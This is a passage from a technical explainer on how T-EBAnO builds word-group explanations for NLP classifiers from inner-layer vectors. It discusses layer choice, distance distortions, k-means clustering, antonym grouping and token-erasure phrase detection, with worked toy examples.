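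These findings concern language models before anyone had trained them to classify reviews. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, studied models after such training, which is closer to T-EBAnO's situation. Their method, LACOAT, clusters the vectors from a whole training corpus and explains a prediction by the clusters to which its most influential tokens belong. They illustrate the effect of depth with a negative review and a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT:

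- At layer 0, the cluster contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable.
- At layer 6, it contained adjectives and adverbs that were negative, like the review.
- At layer 12, the most influential token was the classification token, so the cluster contained whole sentences instead of words.

Yu and colleagues found the last layer the most informative for relating a review to similar training examples. T-EBAnO has to distinguish the words within a single review, and the cluster at layer 6 looks better suited to that.

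Their measurements also show how abruptly a classifier's vectors can reorganise between layers. They counted how often the most influential token fell into a cluster where over 90% of the tokens came from reviews with the predicted label. For BERT, this happened 32% of the time at layer 9 and more than 99% of the time at layers 10, 11 and 12. If T-EBAnO's BERT behaves similarly, its sum combines one layer from before the reorganisation with three from after it.

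Separating reviews by label does not necessarily help to group words within a review. Suppose training adds the same "negative" component to the vector of every word in a negative review. The component makes the review easy to distinguish from a positive one, but it cancels out when one word's vector is subtracted from another's, so it does not affect the distances between them. T-EBAnO benefits only if the late layers also separate the words that caused the prediction from the rest. Ventura and colleagues tested how the results changed with the weights in their scoring formula, but not with the choice of layers, so it remains unclear whether the last four are a good choice.

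### Whether a position still stands for its word

T-EBAnO clusters the vector at the position of "awful" and then deletes the word. This makes sense only if the vector still represents that word after many rounds of mixing. Abdelhalim and colleagues argue that in deep layers it does not. They found that the cosine between the vector at each position and the input embedding at that position had dropped "substantially" by the middle layers, but they give no figures.

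A falling cosine between a word's vector and its original is weak evidence that the word's identity has been lost. If a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees, each would have a cosine of zero with its original, but reversing the rotation would recover every word. A better test allows for reversible changes like this.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 21,723 tokens through the pretrained BERT that T-EBAnO's sentiment classifier starts from. They trained a linear map to turn the vectors at a given layer back into input embeddings, then tested it on texts it had not been trained on. They counted a token as identified if the map's output was closer to that token's input embedding than to any other in the same text.

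Without the map, the vectors stayed close to their original embeddings up to layer 4, after which identification declined steadily. This agrees with what Abdelhalim and colleagues observed. With the map, Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of tokens from the last layer. The test is easier than that figure suggests, because each token only had to be picked out of its own text, and texts averaged 58 tokens. Input embeddings also contain the token's position, which could help, although Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of that information after layer 3. Even so, the 93% result is hard to reconcile with the view that deep vectors no longer correspond to words.

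Being able to identify a word does not mean that the word makes up most of the vector. To measure its share, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly the vector at position *j* responds to small changes in each input embedding *x*ᵢ:

contribution of token *i* = |∂*v*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ| / Σₖ |∂*v*ⱼ/∂*x*ₖ|

| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own vector | Tokens that are not the main contributor to their own vector |
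|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, almost 90% of the measured contribution typically comes from other tokens, but it is spread across many of them. In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so the word itself still contributes about six times as much as an average token. The measure only captures responses to tiny changes, not to the deletion of a word.

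*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) supports the more moderate view. It analyzed both attention and the path that carries each vector past the attention step, and found less mixing than earlier work had suggested. A plausible cause, according to the paper, is that BERT is trained to reproduce some visible tokens as well as to predict hidden words, which encourages it to preserve the identity of visible tokens.

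Clustering uses the distances between vectors as they are. For grouping, the amount of information mixed in from other words therefore matters more than whether a trained map can undo the mixing. A late-layer vector is best understood as representing a word together with its surroundings. Brunner and colleagues found that the nearest words in the text contribute most at every depth, so adjacent words may have similar vectors just because they are adjacent. This might help explain why T-EBAnO put "bad" and "movie" in the same group. However, deleting "movie" removes only that word, not the information about "bad" that its vector had absorbed.

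### How distances can mislead

The inner-layer vectors of two unrelated words usually have a cosine similarity well above zero. Ethayarajh found that in nearly all the layers of the three models, the vectors lay in a narrow cone, so even random pairs of words pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

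A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. If random pairs average 0.99, a pair at 0.95 is unusually dissimilar. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average for random pairs at the same layer. Crowding probably also affected a classifier that Yu and colleagues trained to assign BERT's vectors to 400 clusters. Its accuracy on held-out vectors fell from 97% at layer 5 to 68% at layer 12. The correct cluster was still usually among its top five predictions at layer 12, which suggests that the clusters had moved close together but had not merged.

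T-EBAnO avoids part of this problem because its clustering algorithm, k-means, uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance. This distance is computed from the differences between vectors, so any large component they all share cancels out. A coordinate that is both large and variable can still distort the distances.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few such coordinates, which it calls rogue dimensions, dominate the usual measures of similarity. In every model it tested, they were particularly sensitive to full stops, the first position in the input, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A cluster can therefore reflect punctuation or position rather than meaning.

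A toy example shows how this happens. Suppose that each vector has three coordinates, one for opinion, one for relevance to film, and a large one that has nothing to do with either:

- "awful" = (1, 0, 30)
- "bad" = (1, 0, 34)
- "film" = (0, 1, 34)
- "movie" = (0, 1, 30)

The distance between "awful" and "bad" is 4, but between "awful" and "movie" it is only 1.41. Clustering would pair "awful" with "movie" and "bad" with "film", entirely because of the third coordinate.

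Standardising corrects this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The third coordinate has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 2, so 30 becomes −1 and 34 becomes 1. Standardising all three coordinates gives (1, −1, −1) for "awful", (1, −1, 1) for "bad", (−1, 1, 1) for "film" and (−1, 1, −1) for "movie".

| Preparation | Distance from "awful" to "bad" | Distance from "awful" to "movie" | Cosine of "awful" and "bad" | Cosine of "awful" and "movie" |
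|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 1.41 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Subtract the mean | 4.00 | 1.41 | −0.78 | 0.78 |
| Standardise | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

After standardising, "awful" is closer to "bad", and "film" is closer to "movie". Subtracting only the mean removes the cone, but it leaves the distances unchanged and makes the cosines worse, because variation in the third coordinate then dominates them.

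PCA does not solve the problem either, because it keeps the directions with the most variance. In the example, the third coordinate has a variance of 4 out of a total of 4.5. A PCA with one component would keep only that coordinate, which accounts for 89% of the variance, and place "awful" and "movie" at the same point. T-EBAnO can keep far more than one component, so a few rogue coordinates would not displace all the others, but they would retain their full weight in the distances. Greco treated standardising and PCA as alternatives, but standardising before applying PCA would guard against rogue coordinates and still reduce the number of dimensions.

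Standardising gives every coordinate the same weight, even those that barely vary and may contain only noise. The means and standard deviations should come from a large sample of texts, since thirteen words are too few to estimate them reliably.

### Decoder-only models

The recipe works poorly for decoder-only models, in which a token's vector reflects only the text before it. Words near the start have little context, so their vectors may look alike for that reason alone. The GPT-2 result shows that the first token is the extreme case, so excluding it from the clustering is safest.

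BERT's training also partly rewards keeping each word identifiable, whereas a decoder is trained to predict the next token. The decoder's last-layer vector at "bad" is used to predict "movie", so it may contain more information about what is likely to follow than about "bad" itself. For a decoder, the middle layers are therefore a more natural place to start than the last four.

In GPT-2, the distance between vectors can also be a poor guide to how words are related. After correcting for random pairs, Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence were no more alike than words drawn at random. On SimLex-999, GPT-2's static vectors scored 0.174 for the first layer and 0.140 for the last, well below BERT's.

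Yu and colleagues got more mixed results when they applied LACOAT to Llama 2, a larger decoder with 32 layers. The most influential token fell into a cluster dominated by the predicted label 71% of the time at layer 20, 76% at layer 24 and 71% at layer 32. Accuracy in assigning vectors to the correct cluster was lowest at layer 8, at 49%, and rose to 66% by the last layer. Crowding in this model evidently does not just increase with depth. The researchers prompted Llama 2 without training it on the task, so its differences from BERT can't be attributed to architecture alone.

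One way to give every word the full context is to feed the review to the decoder twice and take the vectors from the second copy. But the model doesn't compute those vectors when it classifies the review normally, which weakens the claim that the groups reflect its actual processing.

### Checks before clustering

Most of these problems are cheap to detect, and a user can run the following checks on a few hundred texts before forming any groups:

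1. Compare two occurrences of the same word in different contexts. If their vectors are identical, the layer is static and the groups will ignore context, as they do for the toxicity classifier.
2. Average the cosine over random pairs of words from different texts, separately for each layer. A similarity score counts as high only if it is well above this baseline.
3. Divide each coordinate's variance by the total variance, which gives its share of the squared distances between words. If all 768 coordinates of BERT contributed equally, each would account for 0.13%. If a handful account for a large part of the total, standardise the vectors before applying PCA.
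4. Train a linear map from the chosen layer back to the input embeddings, as Brunner and colleagues did, and test it on new texts. If it often fails to identify the word at a position, deleting that word is a poor test of what the vector represents.
5. Check whether words that are close in the embedding space are mostly neighbours in the text, or mostly share a position or punctuation mark. If so, the clusters will largely reproduce the layout of the text.
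6. Repeat the grouping with one layer instead of four, with a middle layer, and with 50 components instead of 30. If "awful" and "bad" stay together throughout, their closeness is unlikely to be an accident of the settings. A pair that comes together under only one setting needs other evidence before anyone treats it as related in the model.

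## Grouping related words within one text

Once each word in a text has a single short vector, T-EBAnO groups the vectors with k-means, a clustering algorithm that requires the number of clusters, *K*, in advance.

### How k-means forms groups

Suppose a review reads "The acting was good but the plot is bad". Leaving out "the" and "but", six words remain. Their invented vectors have two coordinates each:

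- "good" = (1, 1) and "bad" = (1, 2)
- "acting" = (6, 1) and "plot" = (6, 2)
- "was" = (5, 6) and "is" = (6, 6)

k-means tries to make the clusters as tight as possible. If *v* is a word's vector and *m* is the mean of the cluster it belongs to, the looseness of a division is

*W* = Σ |*v* − *m*|², summed over all words

With *K* = 3, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick three words at random as the starting centres, here "good", "acting" and "plot".
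2. Assign every word to its nearest centre. "Bad" joins "good", while "was" and "is" join "plot", about 4 units away. "Acting" is on its own.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its cluster. The centres are now (1, 1.5), (6, 1) and (5.7, 4.7).
4. Assign the words again. "Plot" is now 2.7 from its own centre but only 1 from the centre at "acting", so it switches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no word switches. Here the centres move once more and the algorithm stops.

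The result is {good, bad}, {acting, plot} and {was, is}, with *W* = 1.5.

Another random start can give a different answer. If the starting centres are "good", "bad" and "acting", the other three words all join "acting". The algorithm then stops with {good}, {bad} and {acting, plot, was, is}, because every word is already nearest to its own centre. This division is much looser, with *W* = 21.5.

The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starts and keep the tightest division. Greco used 150 starts of up to 5,000 rounds each. In this example, the remedy discards the division that separates "good" from "bad", which is more useful for explaining a sentiment classifier. k-means does not use the classifier's output, so a tight cluster is not necessarily informative.

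### The search over *K*

The right number of clusters, *K*, is not known in advance for a given review, so T-EBAnO tries every value from 2 up to the square root of the number of tokens plus one. Ventura and colleagues set this upper limit empirically. In a long text, too few clusters result in large groups that mix influential words with irrelevant ones, while too many make the search slow.

Every cluster at every *K* is a candidate explanation. T-EBAnO deletes each cluster's words, runs the classifier on the remaining text and records the change in its output. It then does the same for every pair of clusters with the same *K*.

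For a text of 200 tokens, the square root of 201 is 14.2, so *K* runs from 2 to 14:

- clusters: 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 104
- pairs: 1 + 3 + 6 + … + 91 = 455

That makes 559 runs of the classifier, compared with 2²⁰⁰ possible subsets of the tokens. The number of clusters grows roughly in proportion to text length, but the number of pairs grows faster. A text of 400 tokens has 209 clusters and 1,330 pairs.

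A few of these runs are of little use. At *K* = 2, the only pair of clusters is the whole text, so deleting it only shows how the classifier responds to an empty input. At *K* = 3, deleting a pair leaves a single cluster.

An example from Ventura and colleagues shows the benefit of trying several numbers of clusters. A classifier labelled the nine-token sentence "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me" positive. With two clusters, a group of three tokens had an influence score of 0.990, on a scale from −1 to 1. With three clusters, a group of two tokens scored 0.999. T-EBAnO selected the two-token group because its selection rule favours groups that are both small and influential.

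The largest *K* allowed for that sentence was three. The review that calls a film "very awful" has 15 tokens if the two full stops count, so its limit is 4, and Greco's search selected four clusters. When the best *K* is the largest one allowed, raising the limit is worthwhile because a finer division might isolate a smaller group. Even at *K* = 14, the clusters of a 200-token text contain about 14 tokens on average, so two important words will often share a cluster with a dozen unimportant ones.

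### Three meanings of "correlated"

Ventura and colleagues describe the words in a cluster as correlated. That could mean any of three things:

| Meaning | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The words have close vectors | "awful" and "dreadful" | Measure the distance between them |
| The words tend to occur together | "Fred" and "Astaire" | Count the texts that contain both |
| The words' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects | "never" and "fails" | Delete them separately, then together |

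k-means detects only close vectors. Words that occur together need not be close, because embeddings mainly reflect the contexts that words share. "Fred" and "Astaire" often appear side by side, but one can rarely replace the other in a sentence.

A joint effect is a property of the classifier's output. If Δ(*A*) is the fall in the label's probability when someone deletes the words in *A*, the interaction between two sets of words is

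*I*(*A*, *B*) = Δ(*A* and *B* together) − Δ(*A*) − Δ(*B*)

For the hypothetical classifier that labels a text negative if it contains either "awful" or "bad", the interaction is 0.94, because deleting either word alone changes nothing. The pattern is similar for the complaint about the Barbara Stanwyck comedy, where deleting the adjectives scored 0.003, deleting the verbs scored 0.137 and deleting both scored 0.915. These scores correspond to falls in probability of less than 0.01, about 0.08 and about 0.91, so the interaction is more than 0.8.

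Words can interact strongly without being alike. That complaint also contains the phrase "NOT funny", where a negation reverses the meaning of an adjective. There is no general reason for the vectors of a negation and an adjective to be close, though attention may make them more similar when the words are neighbours.

The joint effect of words is also hard to guess from the separate words. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (2018) examined phrases that mix positive and negative words. Guessing a phrase's sentiment from its most strongly charged word was right for 67% of two-word phrases and 70% of three-word phrases, compared with 57% and 61% for always guessing the more common sentiment. The study looked at the sentiment of phrases rather than the behaviour of a classifier, but a good sentiment classifier has to handle the same irregularity.

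T-EBAnO measures joint effects when it deletes a cluster or a pair of clusters, but only for groups it has already formed from words with close embeddings. If "not" and "funny" are in different clusters, it can delete them together only by deleting both clusters entirely.

### Antonyms in the same group

The invented review contains a cluster, {good, bad}, whose members push the classifier in opposite directions. Suppose "bad" adds 3 to the gap between the classifier's scores for negative and positive, "good" subtracts 3, and the rest of the review adds 1:

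| Deleted | Gap | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.73 |
| "good" | 4 | 0.98 |
| "bad" | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 1 | 0.73 |

T-EBAnO would treat the cluster as irrelevant because deleting it has no effect, even though it contains the two most influential words in the review. Pairing clusters doesn't help, because that only deletes more words along with these two. A larger *K* helps only if k-means then separates the two words, which it is unlikely to do when their embeddings are very close.

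Static embeddings are prone to this problem because antonyms occur in similar contexts. In GloVe, the words most similar to "small" are a mix of synonyms, antonyms and irrelevant words, according to *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (2024). T-EBAnO's groups for the toxicity classifier come from an input layer that was initialized with GloVe, so they probably have some of the same problem.

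*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites studies that found the same limitation in transformer embeddings, even though these take context into account. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle layers of all three models, average cosine similarities were nearly the same for synonyms and antonyms. A linear probe distinguished the relations much better. It used the average vector of a sentence such as "The word A relates to B" to classify each pair into one of five categories, including "no relation". At its best layer in Llama, it correctly identified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs.

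The vectors therefore contain the information, but the distances between them don't reveal it. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Diera and Scherp gave sentences to the probe but measured the cosines without them. If each word went into the model alone, it was in first position, where GPT-2's vectors are nearly identical for any word. Some of the similarity may come from position instead of meaning.

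### Whether fine-tuning separates them

Diera and Scherp studied base models, but T-EBAnO explains classifiers that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on a task such as labelling reviews. This training could move the embeddings of "good" and "bad" apart.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Pupil Has Become the Master* (2019), which extracted new static word embeddings from a model trained on sentiment. In these embeddings, words with the same sentiment generally became similar, and words with opposite sentiment became dissimilar. So training on sentiment can overcome the effect of shared contexts, at least when each word has only one vector.

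In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered contextual word vectors from BERT and two related models before and after fine-tuning on film-review sentences. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters the same way. The base models had neither kind in any layer, but after fine-tuning both appeared in the final layers.

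This measures the sentiment of the sentence, not of the word, and separating texts by label may not separate the words within one text. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that fine-tuning increases the distances between examples with different labels while largely preserving the original layout, which also leaves open whether it separates the words within one text.

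Two other results from Durrani and colleagues are more encouraging. Putting a single word from the most effective clusters in front of a sentence with the opposite label flipped BERT's prediction in 41 to 45% of cases, so those words evidently had some influence outside the sentences they came from. Fewer than 5% of the clusters in the fine-tuned BERT's final layers matched a part of speech, compared with up to 23% in the base model. Groups from the late layers of a sentiment classifier are therefore less likely to form just because the words are all adjectives.

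None of these experiments measured the distance between "good" and "bad" within one review, which is the case relevant to T-EBAnO. An easy test would be to collect reviews that contain both words and check how often k-means puts them in the same cluster.

The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes two ways to repair embeddings. One adds a training objective that keeps words of differing sentiment apart, and the other adjusts the vectors after training. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an adjustment called counter-fitting, which uses word lists to push antonyms apart and draw synonyms together. But repaired vectors no longer show how the classifier represents the words, which was the reason for using its inner vectors.

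A better safeguard is to leave the vectors unchanged and check the groups by deleting each word separately, which takes 200 extra runs for a 200-token text. If a group contains words with strong effects in opposite directions, the user can split it by direction and test each part. This check finds words whose effects cancel out, but it can miss words that duplicate each other, because deleting only one of them may have no effect.

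### Parts of speech and sentences

T-EBAnO also has two ways to form groups without using the model's internals. One sorts words by part of speech into adjectives, nouns, verbs, adverbs and everything else. The other treats each sentence as a group. T-EBAnO tests pairs of groups here too, but never combines groups from different methods, such as the adjectives with a cluster.

With these groups, an explanation can be as simple as "the adjectives determined the prediction", whereas a cluster may have no obvious theme. The groups also help check whether the classifier relies on a sensible kind of word. For example, a sentiment classifier should normally depend on adjectives.

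The rigidity of part-of-speech and sentence groups is a disadvantage. An adjective group contains every favourable and unfavourable adjective in the text, so the antonym problem is unavoidable in a mixed review. Sentences keep a phrase such as "NOT funny" intact, but they fail when the evidence is repeated elsewhere, as in the "very awful" review, where each sentence is negative on its own. Greco points out that the problem gets worse with length. A longer review has more adjectives, so the adjective group grows, while a single sentence becomes a smaller part of the text.

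### How often the groups explain a prediction

Ventura and colleagues compared the methods on 400 film reviews. They called a group informative if its influence score was at least 0.5. For a label that starts at 0.99, that means a fall to about 0.56 or lower. The table gives the share of reviews with at least one informative group:

| Type of group | Single groups | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 75% | 86% |
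| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% |
| Sentences | 22% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 80% | 90% |

Clusters did best, but they also had far more chances to change the label. A 200-token review yields 104 clusters but only five parts of speech, or 559 and 15 with pairs included. The measure also ignores the size of the group. At *K* = 2, one of the two clusters must contain at least half of the text, and deleting half of a review can easily change its label. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of attempts and the same number of words to delete.

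Pairing raised the figure for parts of speech by 37 percentage points and for clusters by only 11. Ventura and colleagues explain that combining adjectives with nouns brings together words such as "bad" and "film", which express sentiment better as a pair. Another likely reason is that two of five groups make up a large part of the text. Clusters can already include different parts of speech, so pairing helps them less.

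The advantage of clusters nearly disappeared on the toxicity classifier. Ventura and colleagues tested 2,250 comments, about half of them toxic, with pairs included:

| Type of group | Toxic comments | Clean comments |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 98% | 12% |
| Parts of speech | 98% | 8% |
| Sentences | 76% | 2% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 15% |

On toxic comments, grouping words by part of speech worked as often as clustering, without needing access to the model's vectors. Grouping by sentence did worse, which Ventura and colleagues take as a sign that toxic words tend to be scattered across a comment.

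### Why "clean" is hard to explain

Suppose a classifier labels a comment toxic if it contains any word from a list of insults, and clean otherwise. Deleting the insults from a toxic comment changes its label, so they form an informative group. Deleting words from a clean comment never changes its label, so deletion can't show that the label depends on the absence of insults.

Adding words can change a "clean" label. Durrani and colleagues put single words from toxic clusters in front of non-toxic sentences. With clusters from the last layer, this changed BERT's prediction to toxic in 59% of cases, while words from non-toxic clusters made a toxic sentence non-toxic in only 9%. For ALBERT, the figures were 92% and 0%. These hate speech classifiers were different from the one that T-EBAnO explained, but the asymmetry is what we would expect from the argument. An informative explanation of "clean"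 would therefore show which added words change the label.

Ventura and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they applied T-EBAnO to models that judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The influential group was usually small and contained the error when the sentence was unacceptable, but usually contained most of the sentence when it was acceptable. They reason that a few wrong tokens are enough to make a sentence incorrect, whereas all its tokens must be right for it to be correct.

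The 12% for clean comments is thus weak evidence against the clusters. It does mean that coverage figures from different tasks, or from different labels in the same task, can be compared only if we know whether each label depends on something present in the text.

### Signs of an unreliable group

The clustering's random starting points can affect whether a review gets an explanation at all. Greco reports that running the clustering several times raised the share of reviews with an influential group, so some reviews had such a group in one run but not in another. Repeating the search improves coverage, but finding an influential group is less impressive after several attempts.

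A simple test is to run k-means many times with different random starts and record how often two words share a cluster:

stability of a pair = runs in which the words share a cluster / all runs

The calculation should use the same *K* each time. If "awful" and "bad" are together in 95 of 100 runs, their grouping hardly depends on chance. If they are together in only 40, the explanation should not present them as a unit. But high stability only shows that the algorithm keeps finding the same group. In the invented review, "good" and "bad" would be together in nearly every run that kept the best of 150 starts.

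Choosing *K* by a standard measure of cluster quality doesn't solve the problem. The silhouette score compares a word's average distance to its own cluster, *d*₁, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *d*₂:

*s* = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / max(*d*₁, *d*₂)

In the cluster {good, bad}, "good" has a high silhouette score, (5.05 − 1) / 5.05 = 0.80, even though grouping the two words hides their effects. Greco tried this score and dropped it because the aim was to find influential groups, not the most clearly separated ones. Durrani and colleagues found no reliable pattern when they used it to choose the number of clusters for a whole corpus.

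T-EBAnO instead chooses *K* by the influence of the resulting groups. This suits its purpose, but it means that finding an influential group doesn't show that grouping words by the closeness of their vectors put the right words together. With 559 attempts, some group may be influential by luck, so the comparison with random groups matters.

Function words such as "was" and "the" also raise doubts. T-EBAnO keeps them if the model's tokenizer does. In the "very awful" review, the cluster {was, awful, bad, movie} had an influence score of 0.984, but {awful, bad} alone scored 0.998. "Was" and "movie" were unnecessary, but a reader who sees all four words highlighted might think they were needed.

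Pruning a group after finding it is safer than removing function words from every group in advance, because a negation such as "not" can reverse a verdict, and BERT once relied on the word "there". With the whole group deleted, the user restores one word at a time and leaves it in the text if the label's probability stays low. A group of 14 words needs only 14 further runs, and the result is a shorter list of words whose deletion still changes the prediction.

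## Finding phrases in inner-layer vectors

T-EBAnO's clusters are scattered sets of words, but people read in phrases. For the review "The acting was not as good as expected", a cluster might contain "acting" and "good" but leave out "not". A reader who saw those two words highlighted would probably think the review praised the acting. The span "not as good as expected" would be a much better feature.

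Spans are easier to search than scattered groups. A 200-word text has 19,900 spans of two or more words, but only 790 of two to five words. Deleting each of these short spans in turn takes 790 runs of the classifier, compared with T-EBAnO's 559 for clusters and pairs. Deciding where a phrase starts and ends is harder. "Not as good", "not as good as" and the full phrase overlap, and deleting any of them may change the probability by about the same amount.

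### Averaging the vectors of a span

The simplest way to represent a span of *n* words is to average their vectors:

*v*(span) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

A user can then compare and cluster spans in the same way as words. But averaging doesn't show which spans are phrases, because every span has an average, "good as" as well as "not as good". Something else, such as a parser, has to supply the candidate spans.

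Averaging also assumes that the result reflects the meaning of the phrase and not just its words. An average of static embeddings can't do this, because "law school" and "school law" have the same average. Contextual embeddings depend on word order, so their averages could differ. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) tested whether these differences match differences in meaning, using BERT, RoBERTa and three related models.

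Their first test used 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, such as "average person" and "ordinary citizen", which scored 0.72. The similarities between averaged vectors matched these ratings well. Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases had the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "law school" and "school law" at 0.38, but "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81. On these pairs, the correlation between vectors and ratings often fell to about zero, because most of the earlier success had come from shared words. It stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences.

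In a second test, a small classifier had to recognise paraphrases when every pair of phrases shared exactly half its words. Its accuracy was at most about 60%, against 50% for guessing. In one item, it had to match "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure" and not with "data infrastructure". Knowing that "communication" resembles "telecommunications" is enough to do that, so the low accuracy may partly reflect a weak classifier, which makes this test less reliable evidence than the reversed pairs.

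Later studies found that phrase vectors have a regular structure, but not one that singles out phrases with a meaning of their own. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, predicted the vectors of 823,000 phrases from the vectors of their two parts. A weighted sum plus a constant generally worked best:

*v*(phrase) ≈ *α*₁*v*(left part) + *α*₂*v*(right part) + *β*

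If the models treated idioms as units, this formula should fit idioms worse than literal phrases, but it fit them only slightly worse. The formula's fit had a correlation of at most 0.19 with people's judgements of how literal a phrase was. In pairs of an idiom and a literal phrase with the same grammar, the formula's fit identified the idiom only 60% of the time for the best model.

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal et al., 2025) studied 8,956 compound words such as "bookstore". In embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the sum of the two parts' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the compound's own vector. BERT's average was 0.89, but random pairs of compounds in BERT were also very similar. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the results differed from those for random pairs, BERT scored 0.29 and the newer embedding models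 about 0.82. The newer models therefore combine words more predictably. But the better a sum predicts a phrase's vector, the less information that vector adds beyond the word vectors.

Other evidence suggests that models do represent how an adjective changes a noun. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, trained linear probes on four families of language models. The probes predicted better than chance whether one phrase implies another, as "red car" implies "red vehicle" but "small elephant" does not imply "small animal". The models often failed when asked such questions directly, which the researchers interpret as a gap between what models encode and what they do. However, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on one test, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question when two answers are equally common, so those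 failures may have more to do with the prompts than with adjectives.

For spans within sentences, Yu and Ettinger recommend averaging vectors from the middle layers. The average is a reasonable summary of a span's words, but it doesn't show that the model treats the span as a unit.

### Traces of a unit inside the model

Language models have to piece some words together, because tokenizers split them in odd places. The tokenizer of Llama 2, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Researchers call the process of recombining the pieces detokenization.

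Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that a representation of the whole word forms at its last piece. They broke up words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token, splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example. By layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the whole word in more than 80% of cases.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such embedding. For these, the researchers inserted the vector of the word's last piece into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote the full word 64% of the time, although the prompt contained no other information about the word. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

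Researchers disagree about how the model does this. Kaplan and colleagues propose that it looks the word up in an "inner lexicon" stored in its MLP blocks. When they removed the MLP contributions that matched the whole word, recovery of artificially split words fell from 85% to 18%. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, agree that the MLP is essential. In twelve models, they found that attention first carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP then combines that signal with the last piece. But when they gradually scaled the MLP's output up or down, the word's representation changed smoothly, with no threshold, which they say rules out a lookup.

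If the model has a lexicon, researchers might be able to extract a list of its units, but if the process is continuous, being a unit is a matter of degree and any list needs an arbitrary cut-off. Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have a single-token form, so their result may not apply to rare words and names.

### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tried to extract such a list. They trained linear probes on the inner-layer vectors of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each probe takes the vector at one position and predicts either the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. They trained a separate set of probes for each layer.

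At most positions, the probes for the current and preceding tokens stayed fairly accurate through the early layers, but at the last token of a name their accuracy collapsed. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon fail to recover either "Wars" or "Star" from the vector at "Wars". Accuracy also collapsed at the last token of words that the tokenizer had split, but fell much less at the first and middle tokens of names. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole. A linear probe can also fail because the information has moved to directions the probe doesn't use, so "erasure" may be too strong a word. The drop in accuracy could still mark where a unit ends.

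The erasure score turns this pattern into a number for any span. Let δ(*t*, *i*) be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe at position *t* gives to the correct token *i* places away. For a span of *n* tokens from position *p* to position *q*, the score is

*ψ* = [δ(*q*, 0) + Σ ± δ(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*), summed over *t* from *p* to *q* and *i* = −1, −2

The sign is plus if the token at *t* + *i* is inside the span and minus if it comes before the span. A span therefore scores highly if its own tokens become harder to read while the tokens before it do not.

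Suppose the text is "We all loved Star Wars", and the probabilities fall by these invented amounts:

| Vector at | Current token | One token back | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loved" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Star" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Wars" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

- "Star Wars" scores (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.0 + 0.9 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.30.
- "loved Star Wars" scores (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 7 = 0.24.
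- "loved Star" scores (0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.0) / 5 = 0.

Feucht and colleagues divide a document by scoring every span and accepting spans from highest to lowest score, skipping any that overlap with one already accepted. The vocabulary consists of the multi-token spans they accepted more than once.

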